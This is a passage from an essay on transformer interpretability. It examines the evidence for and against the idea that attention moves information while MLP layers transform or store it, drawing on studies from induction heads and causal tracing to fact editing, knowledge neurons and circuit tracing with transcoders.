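The strongest evidence came from switching heads off. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. In small models with MLPs it also fell, but Olsson and colleagues drew a weaker conclusion there, because an MLP could be doing part of the work on what a head delivers, and removing the head would then remove the MLP's contribution too. They had no such experiments for the largest models. Their own grades for the combined evidence were:

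| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later ran the switching-off test on language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted synthetic token sequences at chance level, and the largest did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This supports the view that induction heads play a causal role in models with MLPs, though only on artificial sequences, where there is little to learn besides repetition.

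Olsson and colleagues also found heads that fit less easily with the claim that a head only moves what it reads. One induction head in their 40-layer model attended from a word in a French or German sentence to the English word that matched the next one. On the random-token test, it scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for copying, while a head that copied literally scored 0.75 and 0.89. The team guessed that later layers had to process the translation head's output further. They also suggested that earlier layers might already represent a word and its translation in similar ways, so the head could simply copy the shared meaning. Both suggestions fit the view that heads move information and other layers transform it, but the team could not test them.

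### Twenty-six heads that find a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, produces one behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On prompts like this, its logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, or odds of about 35 to 1.

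To find the heads responsible, the team recorded what a head writes when the sentence contains three unrelated names. They put that output into the original run and let it affect only the final scores or one chosen group of later heads. If the gap between Mary and John shrank a lot, the head mattered. Working backwards from the output, they arrived at this sequence:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John", or to the token after it, and record where the first "John" stands.
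2. At the end of the sentence, the "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) pick up this record and use it to change the queries of later heads, so that those heads avoid John.
3. The "name mover" heads attend to Mary, with an average weight of 0.59, and raise her score.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including the induction heads and some that make the right answer less likely. When every other head was fixed at an average output, the circuit retained 87% of the gap.

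The name movers are a good example of heads that copy. Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices and converted the result to word scores. The name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So copying may be a good description of only a few specialised heads, at least for names.

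In the other steps, heads detect which name occurs twice and reduce later heads' attention to it. This comparison happens in the attention scores, so the task is also evidence against the claim that the non-linear computation happens in the MLPs.

But the study doesn't show that attention solves the task alone. The team never intervened on MLPs in the main experiments, so the 87% includes whatever all twelve MLPs contribute. In early tests, GPT-2 small could still do the task after the team removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first. The team's measurements of one head's effect on another also included paths through MLPs, and the copy score starts from the vector after the first MLP has changed it.

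The list of heads is also incomplete. When the team removed all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The effects differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56. The task has still become a standard test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because researchers can compare new findings with the named heads.

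### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues hypothesised that the key-value memories in MLPs store individual facts, such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin", and that a few "knowledge neurons" express each one. The 2020 key-value paper had looked for word patterns in these memories. Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides.

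To find the neurons for a fact, they gave each neuron $i$ in each MLP a score. If $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is $w$, and $\bar w$ is its actual activation, the score is

$$\text{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar w)\,d\alpha$$

They kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum, then discarded any that did not recur across differently worded prompts for the same fact. The data covered 27,738 facts, with about nine prompts per fact.

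This procedure found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. The team had adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average lay between two and five, so the figure partly reflects that choice. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, for example from 0.50 to about 0.35. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same interventions on neurons chosen only because they were highly active changed it by about −1.5% and −1.3%, respectively.

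The first of these results was partly guaranteed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals

$$P(\bar w)-P(0)$$

which is exactly the probability that the model loses when someone sets that one neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore picked neurons whose removal hurts the answer, then removed them and found that the answer suffered. The doubling test is more independent. So is a test on sentences from the web, in which the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the sentence contained both parts of the fact and 0.019 when it contained only the first.

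A larger gap is that the method did not test attention heads, a comparison that the claim about stored knowledge needs. It scored only MLP neurons, and only at the blank, so it can show that some of these neurons influence a fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) has since extended the search to models that handle images as well as text.

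### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did compare the two kinds of layer. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and they tested it on 1,000 facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is "Seattle":

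1. In the clean run, they save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise is three times the usual spread of those vectors, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer. Everything after it runs normally.

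If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{\text{restored}}$ in the third, then

$$\text{total effect}=P-P_*,\qquad \text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}-P_*$$

For a similar prompt about the Space Needle, the model GPT-J gave probabilities of 0.923 and 0.001 in the first two runs. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the probability lost to the noise.

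In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one whole vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. The team then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, attention mattered more.

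To test whether the restored vectors worked through the MLPs, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration with the MLP outputs at that position frozen at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they must have worked through later MLPs. Freezing attention outputs instead did not cause this loss.

From this they hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs receive a vector encoding the subject and recall its properties, that these outputs add up, and that "the summed information is copied to the last token by attention at high layers". They noted that this agreed with both the key-value account of MLPs and the 2021 account of attention as copying. The ideas that attention moves information and that MLPs transform it had come from different research groups, and this hypothesis combined them into a claim about how a trained model recalls a fact.

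The hypothesis locates a fact in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. Causal tracing is indirect evidence for this, because restoring a vector recovers the answer if the information passes through it, whether or not the layer that wrote the vector stored the fact. The freezing experiment adds more specific evidence. It shows that MLPs have to do something to the vector, and retrieving a fact is the natural candidate.

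### Editing a fact, and what an edit proves

Meng and colleagues tested the storage claim by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory. A matrix $W$ stores the pair $(k,v)$ if $Wk=v$. To replace "Seattle" with "Paris", ROME takes these steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts ending in "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last subject token. This average is the key $k_*$.
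2. It searches for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" while its other predictions about the Space Needle change as little as possible.
3. It adds a correction to the matrix so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

$C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text and limits the damage to other memories. Suppose $k_*=(1,0)$, the old answer is $(2,1)$ and the new one is $(0,3)$. Without $C$, the correction adds $(-2,2)$ to the output for $k_*$. It does not change the output for $(0,1)$, but it also adds $(-2,2)$ to the output for $(1,1)$, because that key overlaps with $k_*$.

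On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this result isn't evidence for the memory account. But the fine-tuned model gave the new answer only 47% of the time when the fact was reworded. Meng and colleagues argued that ROME generalised well and had little effect on other subjects, while the methods they compared it with lacked one or the other of these strengths.

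A successful edit shows that an MLP can hold a new fact, but not that it held the old one. The algebra behind the edit doesn't require an MLP, because any matrix can act as such a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same edit to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model that has no separate attention and MLP layers.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, already recalled correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. They measured success as the edit's increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible.

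At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits, yet edits inside the range worked on them anyway. A regression gave the same answer:

| Used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
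| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

This contrast may be partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the failure at layer 28. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

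Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers, so edits could be expected to succeed at many layers. Hase and colleagues similarly suggested that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer would then override what other layers add. But Meng and colleagues' conjecture doesn't cover edits that work well outside the middle layers, and a successful edit can no longer be taken to confirm that a trace has found where a fact is stored.

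Hase and colleagues thought tracing answered a different question, namely where the model carries information about a fact, and they accepted that it had revealed a role for early and middle MLPs at the last subject token. They traced only MLP layers, so their result does not show whether attention layers might store facts.

### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave this mismatch as their reason for studying how a model retrieves a fact. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which is completed by "Apple".

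Because only attention carries information between positions, the team could cut the connection between two positions by masking one from the other, just as the model already masks later positions. Information could still have moved between them in earlier layers, so the team blocked several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. The results suggested that factual recall happens in three stages.

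In the enrichment step, information about the subject builds up in the vector at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues read this vector with the logit lens and measured what share of its top 50 words, excluding common words, also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

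Information from words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last position first. Blocking attention to the positions of these words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%.

In the middle and upper layers, the last position attends to the subject and extracts the requested property. Blocking this attention lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position ranked the right answer first for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs.

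The first stage supports the view that MLPs supply much of what the model knows about a subject, and it places this in lower layers than Meng and colleagues had emphasised. The last stage fits the copying account badly, because the answers that attention extracted had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector. The head therefore selected content from far down the ranking instead of just passing on the top content. This ranking depends on the logit lens, which the team acknowledged is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

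To see where the selection came from, Geva and colleagues treated the heads' value and output matrices as tables mapping input words to output words, much as the 2021 article had done with skip-trigrams. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. These associations were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and some heads held hundreds of them.

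So heads in models with MLPs also store facts, like the head that linked "Israel" and "K" to "nes" in a model without MLPs. The table check is rough, because a head in the upper layers reads the enriched vector, not the bare token. Still, it contradicts the claim that stored knowledge sits *only* in the MLPs. Extraction also depends on the enriched subject, since it fell by up to half when the team gave later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer. An MLP may add several facts about a subject, a head may hold a link to one of them, and the model uses both.

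### Do MLPs store knowledge or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected to the word "knowledge" and to the evidence behind it. They first applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every noun pair with "these" or "those". Setting that neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely, as expected if it encoded a rule about grammatical number. It also made "scattered" less likely, though that word is not grammatically plural and only tends to occur with plural nouns.

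Grammar was localised about as sharply as facts, and in the same top layers. Changing the neurons had little effect on the model's choices, flipping at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a right and a wrong determiner. For facts, Niu and colleagues cited an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the data.

Niu and colleagues also challenged causal tracing. The division between MLPs at an early site and attention at a late one disappeared on grammar prompts and was missing from many traces of facts, so they called it unstable. This result matters more to the combined hypothesis than their others do, because the hypothesis rests on that division.

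Niu and colleagues also checked what ROME edits leave unchanged. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model's output recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. The direct edits succeeded at least 96% of the time on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, but far fewer carried over to reversed or reworded facts. They concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

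Much of this depends on what counts as knowledge. A model could store "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" as separate entries, so that editing one would not change the other. That would be an odd kind of knowledge, but it would still be storage, which is all the 2020 conjecture about key-value memories required. The neurons found to encode grammar could also store facts. On the narrower question of whether MLP weights hold learned associations, Niu and colleagues partly agree with the view they criticise.

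Hase and colleagues had suggested that understanding a model's mechanism may not help anyone change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues thought it would help if researchers examined the whole circuit, including attention, and stopped editing only MLPs. Editing methods have still kept to the MLPs. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) names four methods, including ROME, that assume facts are stored in early or middle MLPs, and tests the assumption by causal tracing in a two-layer toy model. The first MLP scored higher than the second, as the assumption predicts, but comparing only two layers is a weak test.

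### A retest on newer models

Nearly all the tracing results came from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model predicted correctly. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered the answer best, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs recovered it better.

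The freezing experiment gave a conflicting result. When Choe and colleagues held these models' early attention outputs at their corrupted values, the recovery barely fell. They judged that freezing had not suppressed attention properly, so they used a cruder test, setting the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They then measured how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. On this test, attention again contributed more than the MLPs in the Qwen-based models.

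Two of the three tests therefore favour attention, and the researchers set the third aside partly because it conflicted with the first. Even if they were right to, the result doesn't show that attention stores the facts. A subject such as "The Space Needle" spans several tokens, and early attention has to combine them at the last token before any layer can look up the subject. Removing that attention would ruin recall even if every fact were stored in the MLPs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether the early heads in Qwen add facts about the subject or only assemble its name.

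## 2020 to 2026: how the short version spread through teaching and surveys

In 2022 Meng and colleagues combined the two halves of the summary into a hypothesis about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Most people encounter the summary in lectures, blog posts or the background sections of other papers, where it usually appears without the word "hypothesis". Some of the vocabulary in those texts came from fields other than interpretability research.

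### Messages on a graph

In 2020 The Gradient published *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* by Chaitanya Joshi, a research engineer in Singapore. A graph neural network works on nodes, such as the members of a social network, and the connections between them. In each layer, every node collects vectors from its neighbours and uses them to update its own. Joshi treated a sentence as a graph in which every word neighbours every other word, and attention as the way a word collects vectors from its neighbours.

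He had no comparable account of the MLP. He said he wasn't sure of the intuition behind it and supposed it was "a sort of hack to re-scale the feature vectors independently of each other".

Five years later Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, a technical paper under the same title, wrote the comparison out in general form. If $h_i$ is the vector at node $i$, a layer computes

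$$m_{ij}=\psi(h_i,h_j),\qquad m_i=\bigoplus_j m_{ij},\qquad h_i^{\text{new}}=\phi(h_i,m_i)$$

The function $\psi$ builds a message from node $j$ to node $i$, $\bigoplus$ combines the messages, for example by adding them, and $\phi$ updates the node. In a transformer, each attention head builds the messages $m_{ij}=A_{ij}W_Vh_j$ and adds them up, and the MLP is $\phi$. This gave the MLP a definite role, without the doubt expressed in 2020. But the argument rests on a match between formulas, which can't show what a trained MLP does.

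A graph network can transform information while sending it, so the match also doesn't imply that messages carry information unchanged. In the general form, $\psi$ is an MLP that takes both vectors. Suppose again that position 1 holds a bit $a$, position 2 holds a bit $b$, and position 1 is the only neighbour of position 2. If $\psi(b,a)=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, the message is already "$a$ AND $b$", and the update only has to store it.

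A transformer's messages are simpler, because the receiving position affects only the number $A_{ij}$. McCormick likes the word "message" partly for this reason. "Attention" suggests to him that a token selects what to take from the others, whereas the other tokens produce the messages without any input from the receiver. The number $A_{ij}$ can still be part of the computation, as it was in the single head that computed AND through its attention score.

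*Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) brought the comparison into interpretability. It combines attention matrices across heads and layers to describe how information flows among the input nodes. An attention matrix records how much each position reads from the others, but not what the value and output matrices do with that information. Elhage and colleagues had also warned that attention patterns can mislead when heads interact. For example, an induction head's pattern shows which token it copies from, but not that it depends entirely on an earlier head to find that token.

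### Token mixing and channel mixing

Another pair of terms came from computer vision. MLP-Mixer, an image-recognition network that Google researchers published in 2021, has no attention. It cuts an image into patches and represents them as a table with one row per patch and one column per channel, or feature. One MLP runs along the columns and combines patches, which the researchers called token mixing. Another runs along the rows and combines features within a patch, which they called channel mixing. In these terms, a transformer's attention is the token mixer and its MLP is the channel mixer.

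Describing the layers as "token mixing" and "channel mixing" is a weaker claim than saying that attention moves information and MLPs transform it. It describes both layers as mixing, and it allows for MLP-Mixer, where an MLP moves information between positions. The terms still fit attention imperfectly, because a single head does both kinds of mixing. In the 2021 formula for a head, $A\otimes W_OW_V$, the pattern $A$ mixes tokens and $W_OW_V$ mixes channels.

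Lee (2025) uses the term even more broadly in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, arguing that much of deep learning is about "learnable information mixing and propagation". This description covers a whole transformer and doesn't give the MLP a separate role.

### Lectures and explainers

In a December 2022 blog post, *Some intuitions about transformers*, Aryaman Arora proposed "information flow" as a better name for attention. He had just spent a week at an interpretability startup, and he warned readers that some of his thoughts "may be pure speculation". He wrote that an attention head works out where information should go and then moves it, and that "the key difference from attention is that MLPs do not move information around".

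He showed that a reader who thinks of attention as moving information can work out why one-layer models have no induction heads. A head can't attend to one token and collect information from the next, so an induction head needs a head in a lower layer to mark the token it should copy.

Arora also wrote that most computation happens in the MLPs, which he said account for 80% of the arithmetic operations in OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta. That figure looks high. Each weight takes part in one multiplication per token, so the MLP's share of the operations in a standard block is at most its two-thirds share of the weights, and less once the attention scores are counted. The number of multiplications is also weak evidence of which layer transforms information, since a head's value and output matrices multiply too. Arora himself thought an MLP might be doing the same thing as those matrices,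 with a ReLU added.

Writers on AI safety forums gave similar explanations around this time. Some argued that because only attention can move information between tokens, moving it must be attention's function. Some also took the success of ROME's edits as support for the key-value account of MLPs, but Hase and colleagues' 2023 results weakened that inference.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a far larger audience with *Let's build GPT* (2023), a video lecture in which he codes a small transformer. It has more than four million views, and one of its chapters is titled "attention as communication".

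Students of Karpathy's lecture passed on his phrase. Breno's *The block for communication followed by computation* credits Karpathy with the "great principle" in its title and assigns computation to "the feedforward linear layer". That description omits the nonlinearity, without which the layer could not even compute AND. A Tufts University teaching guide describes its notebook as "mostly the same" as Karpathy's. Any count of texts that use his phrase would therefore include many that derive from this one lecture.

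The lesson page of 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's mathematics video channel, describes vectors that "communicate with each other to update their values based on context". This is nearly Karpathy's metaphor, but the lesson divides the work differently. Its example is the word "model", which means different things in "machine learning model" and "fashion model". On the strict division of labour, attention would bring "fashion" to the position of "model" and an MLP would then work out the new meaning. In the lesson, the attention block does both.

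*information flow in transformers*, a post by nostalgebraist from 2023 or later, teaches only the first half of the view, that attention moves information. It describes a transformer as a program that runs once for each word and shares a series of memory blocks with its runs on other words. At each block, the program writes to its own cell, then reads its own and all earlier cells. The post describes the steps between blocks only as "calculate some things".

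To predict "dog" after "Fido is a", the run on "a" needs information about Fido. At the first block, it can read only what the run on "Fido" wrote before reading anything, so it gets information about that word alone. From the second block on, it can also get information about how words relate. If each run had to start after the analysis of "Fido" was finished, the program could not process all positions in parallel during training.

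All of this is true by construction. The post never mentions MLPs, so it makes no claim about where transformation happens or where knowledge is stored. It uses "memory" roughly as the 2015 work on memory networks did, for entries computed from the text, whereas Geva and colleagues used it for entries in the weights.

### The split as a premise

The abstract of *One Wide Feedforward Is All You Need* (2023) opens by distinguishing attention, which "captures interdependencies between words", from the feed-forward network (FFN), which "non-linearly transforms each input token independently". Pires, Lopes and colleagues write in the introduction, but not in the abstract, that the FFN's role "remains under-explored". The two statements are compatible because the first describes the architecture and the second describes trained models.

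Having stated the split, Pires and colleagues tested how much a translation model needs its MLPs. They trained English–German models with six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation:

| Model | BLEU | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP per layer | 35.6 | 228M |
| No MLPs in the encoder | 34.7 | 178M |
| No MLPs in the decoder | 35.2 | 178M |
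| No MLPs at all | 33.5 | 127M |
| One very wide MLP shared by all encoder layers, none in the decoder | 36.5 | 228M |

Removing every MLP lowered the score by 2.1 points, but that model also had 44% fewer parameters, so the loss can't be attributed to the missing non-linearity alone. The best model in the table had no MLPs in its decoder. These models were trained without the missing layers, so their attention layers could adapt. The scores therefore show that a translation decoder has little need for MLPs, but they don't measure how much a decoder trained with MLPs uses them.

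They motivated the experiment with the key-value account, but relied on it more than it justifies. They cited Geva and colleagues' observation that neighbouring layers capture overlapping classes of patterns as a sign of redundancy. However, two layers can both respond to shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, without responding to the same last words. The experiments are much better evidence of redundancy than Geva and colleagues' annotation was.

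Surveys of interpretability research have been more careful. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) write that a head's OV circuit "moves (and transforms)" information from the attended position. Some of the heads they list do transform information, such as those that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". They call the key-value account of MLPs a "perspective". One of their examples fits the usual summary well. When GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from the year 1814 to the year 18", attention heads attend to the starting date, and MLPs in later layers compute which years come after it.

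In their survey, Ferrando and colleagues correctly explain what a positive eigenvalue means, but the passage presents the statistic as a way to detect copying heads without the 2021 caveat that a matrix can pass the eigenvalue test for copying while some tokens lower their own scores.

Papers on other subjects often describe MLPs only as a formality. *KurdSTS* (2025), on measuring how similar two Kurdish sentences are in meaning, describes an FFN that lets the model "process and transform the token representations". *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes only the architecture, in words close to those of the 2017 transformer paper.

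*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) studies connections between neurons in different layers, and its background section adopts the key-value reading. The FFN "can thus be seen as retrieving" the stored vectors with matching keys and adding them up. The hedge is fair, but calling the stored vectors "concept vectors" is generous, since many of the top words that Geva and colleagues' annotators read in 2022 did not fit any concept. The researchers describe attention in the same way, so the two kinds of layer look alike on the output side. Each number in the heads' combined output sets how strongly one column of the output matrix enters the residual stream.

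The same section mistakenly describes each layer as applying "these blocks independently at each token position", where the blocks include attention. Read literally, that is true of the MLP but not of attention, which moves information between positions.

### The wordings side by side

| Date | Text | Wording | Claim | Source or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues | "applied to each position separately and identically" | An MLP acts within one position | Follows from the formula beside it |
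| 2020 | The Gradient | "a sort of hack to re-scale the feature vectors" | MLPs adjust the scale of vectors | "I suppose" |
| 2021 | Elhage and colleagues | "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information" | Heads mainly move information | A derivation, which covers any linear change on the way |
| 2022 | Arora | "MLPs do not move information around" | An MLP acts within one position | A general warning about speculation |
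| 2023 | Pires and colleagues, abstract | "non-linearly transforms each input token independently" | MLPs transform, within one position | None until the introduction |
| Undated | Breno | "Communication followed by computation" | Attention moves, MLPs compute | Credits Karpathy, no qualification |
| Undated | 3Blue1Brown | "communicate with each other to update their values" | Attention moves and changes information | None in the sentence |
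| 2024 | Ferrando and colleagues | "moves (and transforms) the information" | Heads do both | The brackets |
| 2025 | *KurdSTS* | "process and transform the token representations" | MLPs transform | None in the sentence |
| 2026 | *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* | "the same parameters are applied to each position independently" | An MLP acts within one position | Follows from the formula beside it |
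| 2026 | Barez and colleagues | "often perform feature transformation and factual knowledge retrieval" | MLPs transform and store | "Often" |
| 2026 | *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* | "can thus be seen as retrieving" | MLPs retrieve stored vectors | "Can be seen as" |

Whether a text hedges seems to depend more on its purpose than on its date. Joshi's doubt about the MLP disappeared between 2020 and 2025, but the surveys of 2024 and 2026 kept their hedges. Writers whose subject is how the model works internally tend to hedge, while writers with only one sentence for the architecture, as in an abstract or a student's notes, leave out the qualifications.

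Twelve texts that weren't chosen at random can show that a wording existed by a certain date, and sometimes where a writer got it. They don't show how common the wording is, and they are poor evidence of what researchers believe. For example, Pires and colleagues wrote that the MLP transforms each token and then built a decoder without an MLP. People also repeat standard sentences in background sections because reviewers expect a background section. To learn what the field believes, someone would have to ask a representative sample of researchers about each claim separately, for instance whether they expect attention heads to store facts.

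### Is the short version worth teaching?

The case for the short version is fairly strong. Its claims about positions are correct, and a beginner who has learned them can answer real questions. Arora's landmark is one example, and his argument about depth is another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but only 12 layers, so information can make at most 12 moves in sequence, however many heads work in parallel. A beginner who started from a list of exceptions would probably take longer to see either point.

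The short version misleads beginners when they become researchers. Someone who has learned that attention only moves information has no reason to search a head for a stored fact, or to suspect that attention scores involve a comparison. Yet Geva and colleagues found factual associations in heads, and Wang and colleagues traced the choice between Mary and John largely through attention.

One could avoid this in barely more words by writing that only attention moves information between positions, and that both attention and MLP layers can transform it. This wording leaves out where knowledge is stored, which is the part that is hardest to determine from the architecture.

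## 2024 to 2026: analysis tools that build the division in

Researchers also built the division of labour into their software. From 2024, teams that wanted to trace a prediction through a whole language model replaced its MLPs with components that were easier to interpret and treated attention as the connections between them. This made such traces possible, but a trace can look like evidence for a division that the researchers built in themselves.

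### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

Sparse autoencoders give readable features on either side of an MLP, but they don't show how the MLP turns one feature into another. Each feature is usually a combination of a great many neurons, and every neuron has its own non-linearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided the neurons altogether. They trained a transcoder, a much wider MLP that receives the original MLP's input $x$ and has to reproduce its output:

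$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first part of the loss rewards accuracy, and the second penalises activity, so only a few of the numbers in $z$ are above zero for any token. Each number in $z$ is a feature, which reads with an encoder vector $e$ and writes a decoder vector $d$.

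At a single position, feature $i$ in an early layer adds $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$ to the input of feature $j$ in a later one. The dot product is one of the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. It doesn't depend on the text, so a researcher can study the connection without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by its direct effect on one GPT-2 feature. The tokens "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames, ranked near the top.

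Between positions, the contribution is the attention weight multiplied by the component of the head's OV output along $e_j$. The method takes the attention weight as given. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, which combines transcoders with sparse autoencoders, acknowledges the same restriction. It says the model becomes strictly linear "with respect to OV and MLP circuits", a list that omits the QK circuit.

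Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as autoencoder features. In a blind test on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random autoencoder features, a difference too small to rank the two.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

In March 2025 Anthropic applied the idea to one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and to an 18-layer test model. The method of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, runs as follows:

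1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest versions had 10 million features for the test model and 30 million for Haiku.
2. They put the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and leave the attention layers alone.
3. For one chosen prompt, they run the original model and record its attention patterns and the divisors in its layer normalisation. They freeze both in the replacement. They also add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's.
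4. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one, adding up all linear paths through the residual stream and the frozen heads.
5. They draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. They push features up or down in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

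Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 2, a head carries its output to the last position with an attention weight of 0.9, and a "say Sally" feature there responds with a strength of 3. The edge between the two features is $2\times0.9\times3=5.4$. The attention weight is treated as a constant, and the head has no node of its own. After step 3, the only remaining non-linear operations are inside the features.

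The team reported these fidelity figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement from step 2 gives the same top next token | 50% of prompts (18-layer model) |
| Error in reproducing MLP outputs | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Haiku) |
| Share of influence that bypasses every error term, one example graph | 0.61 |
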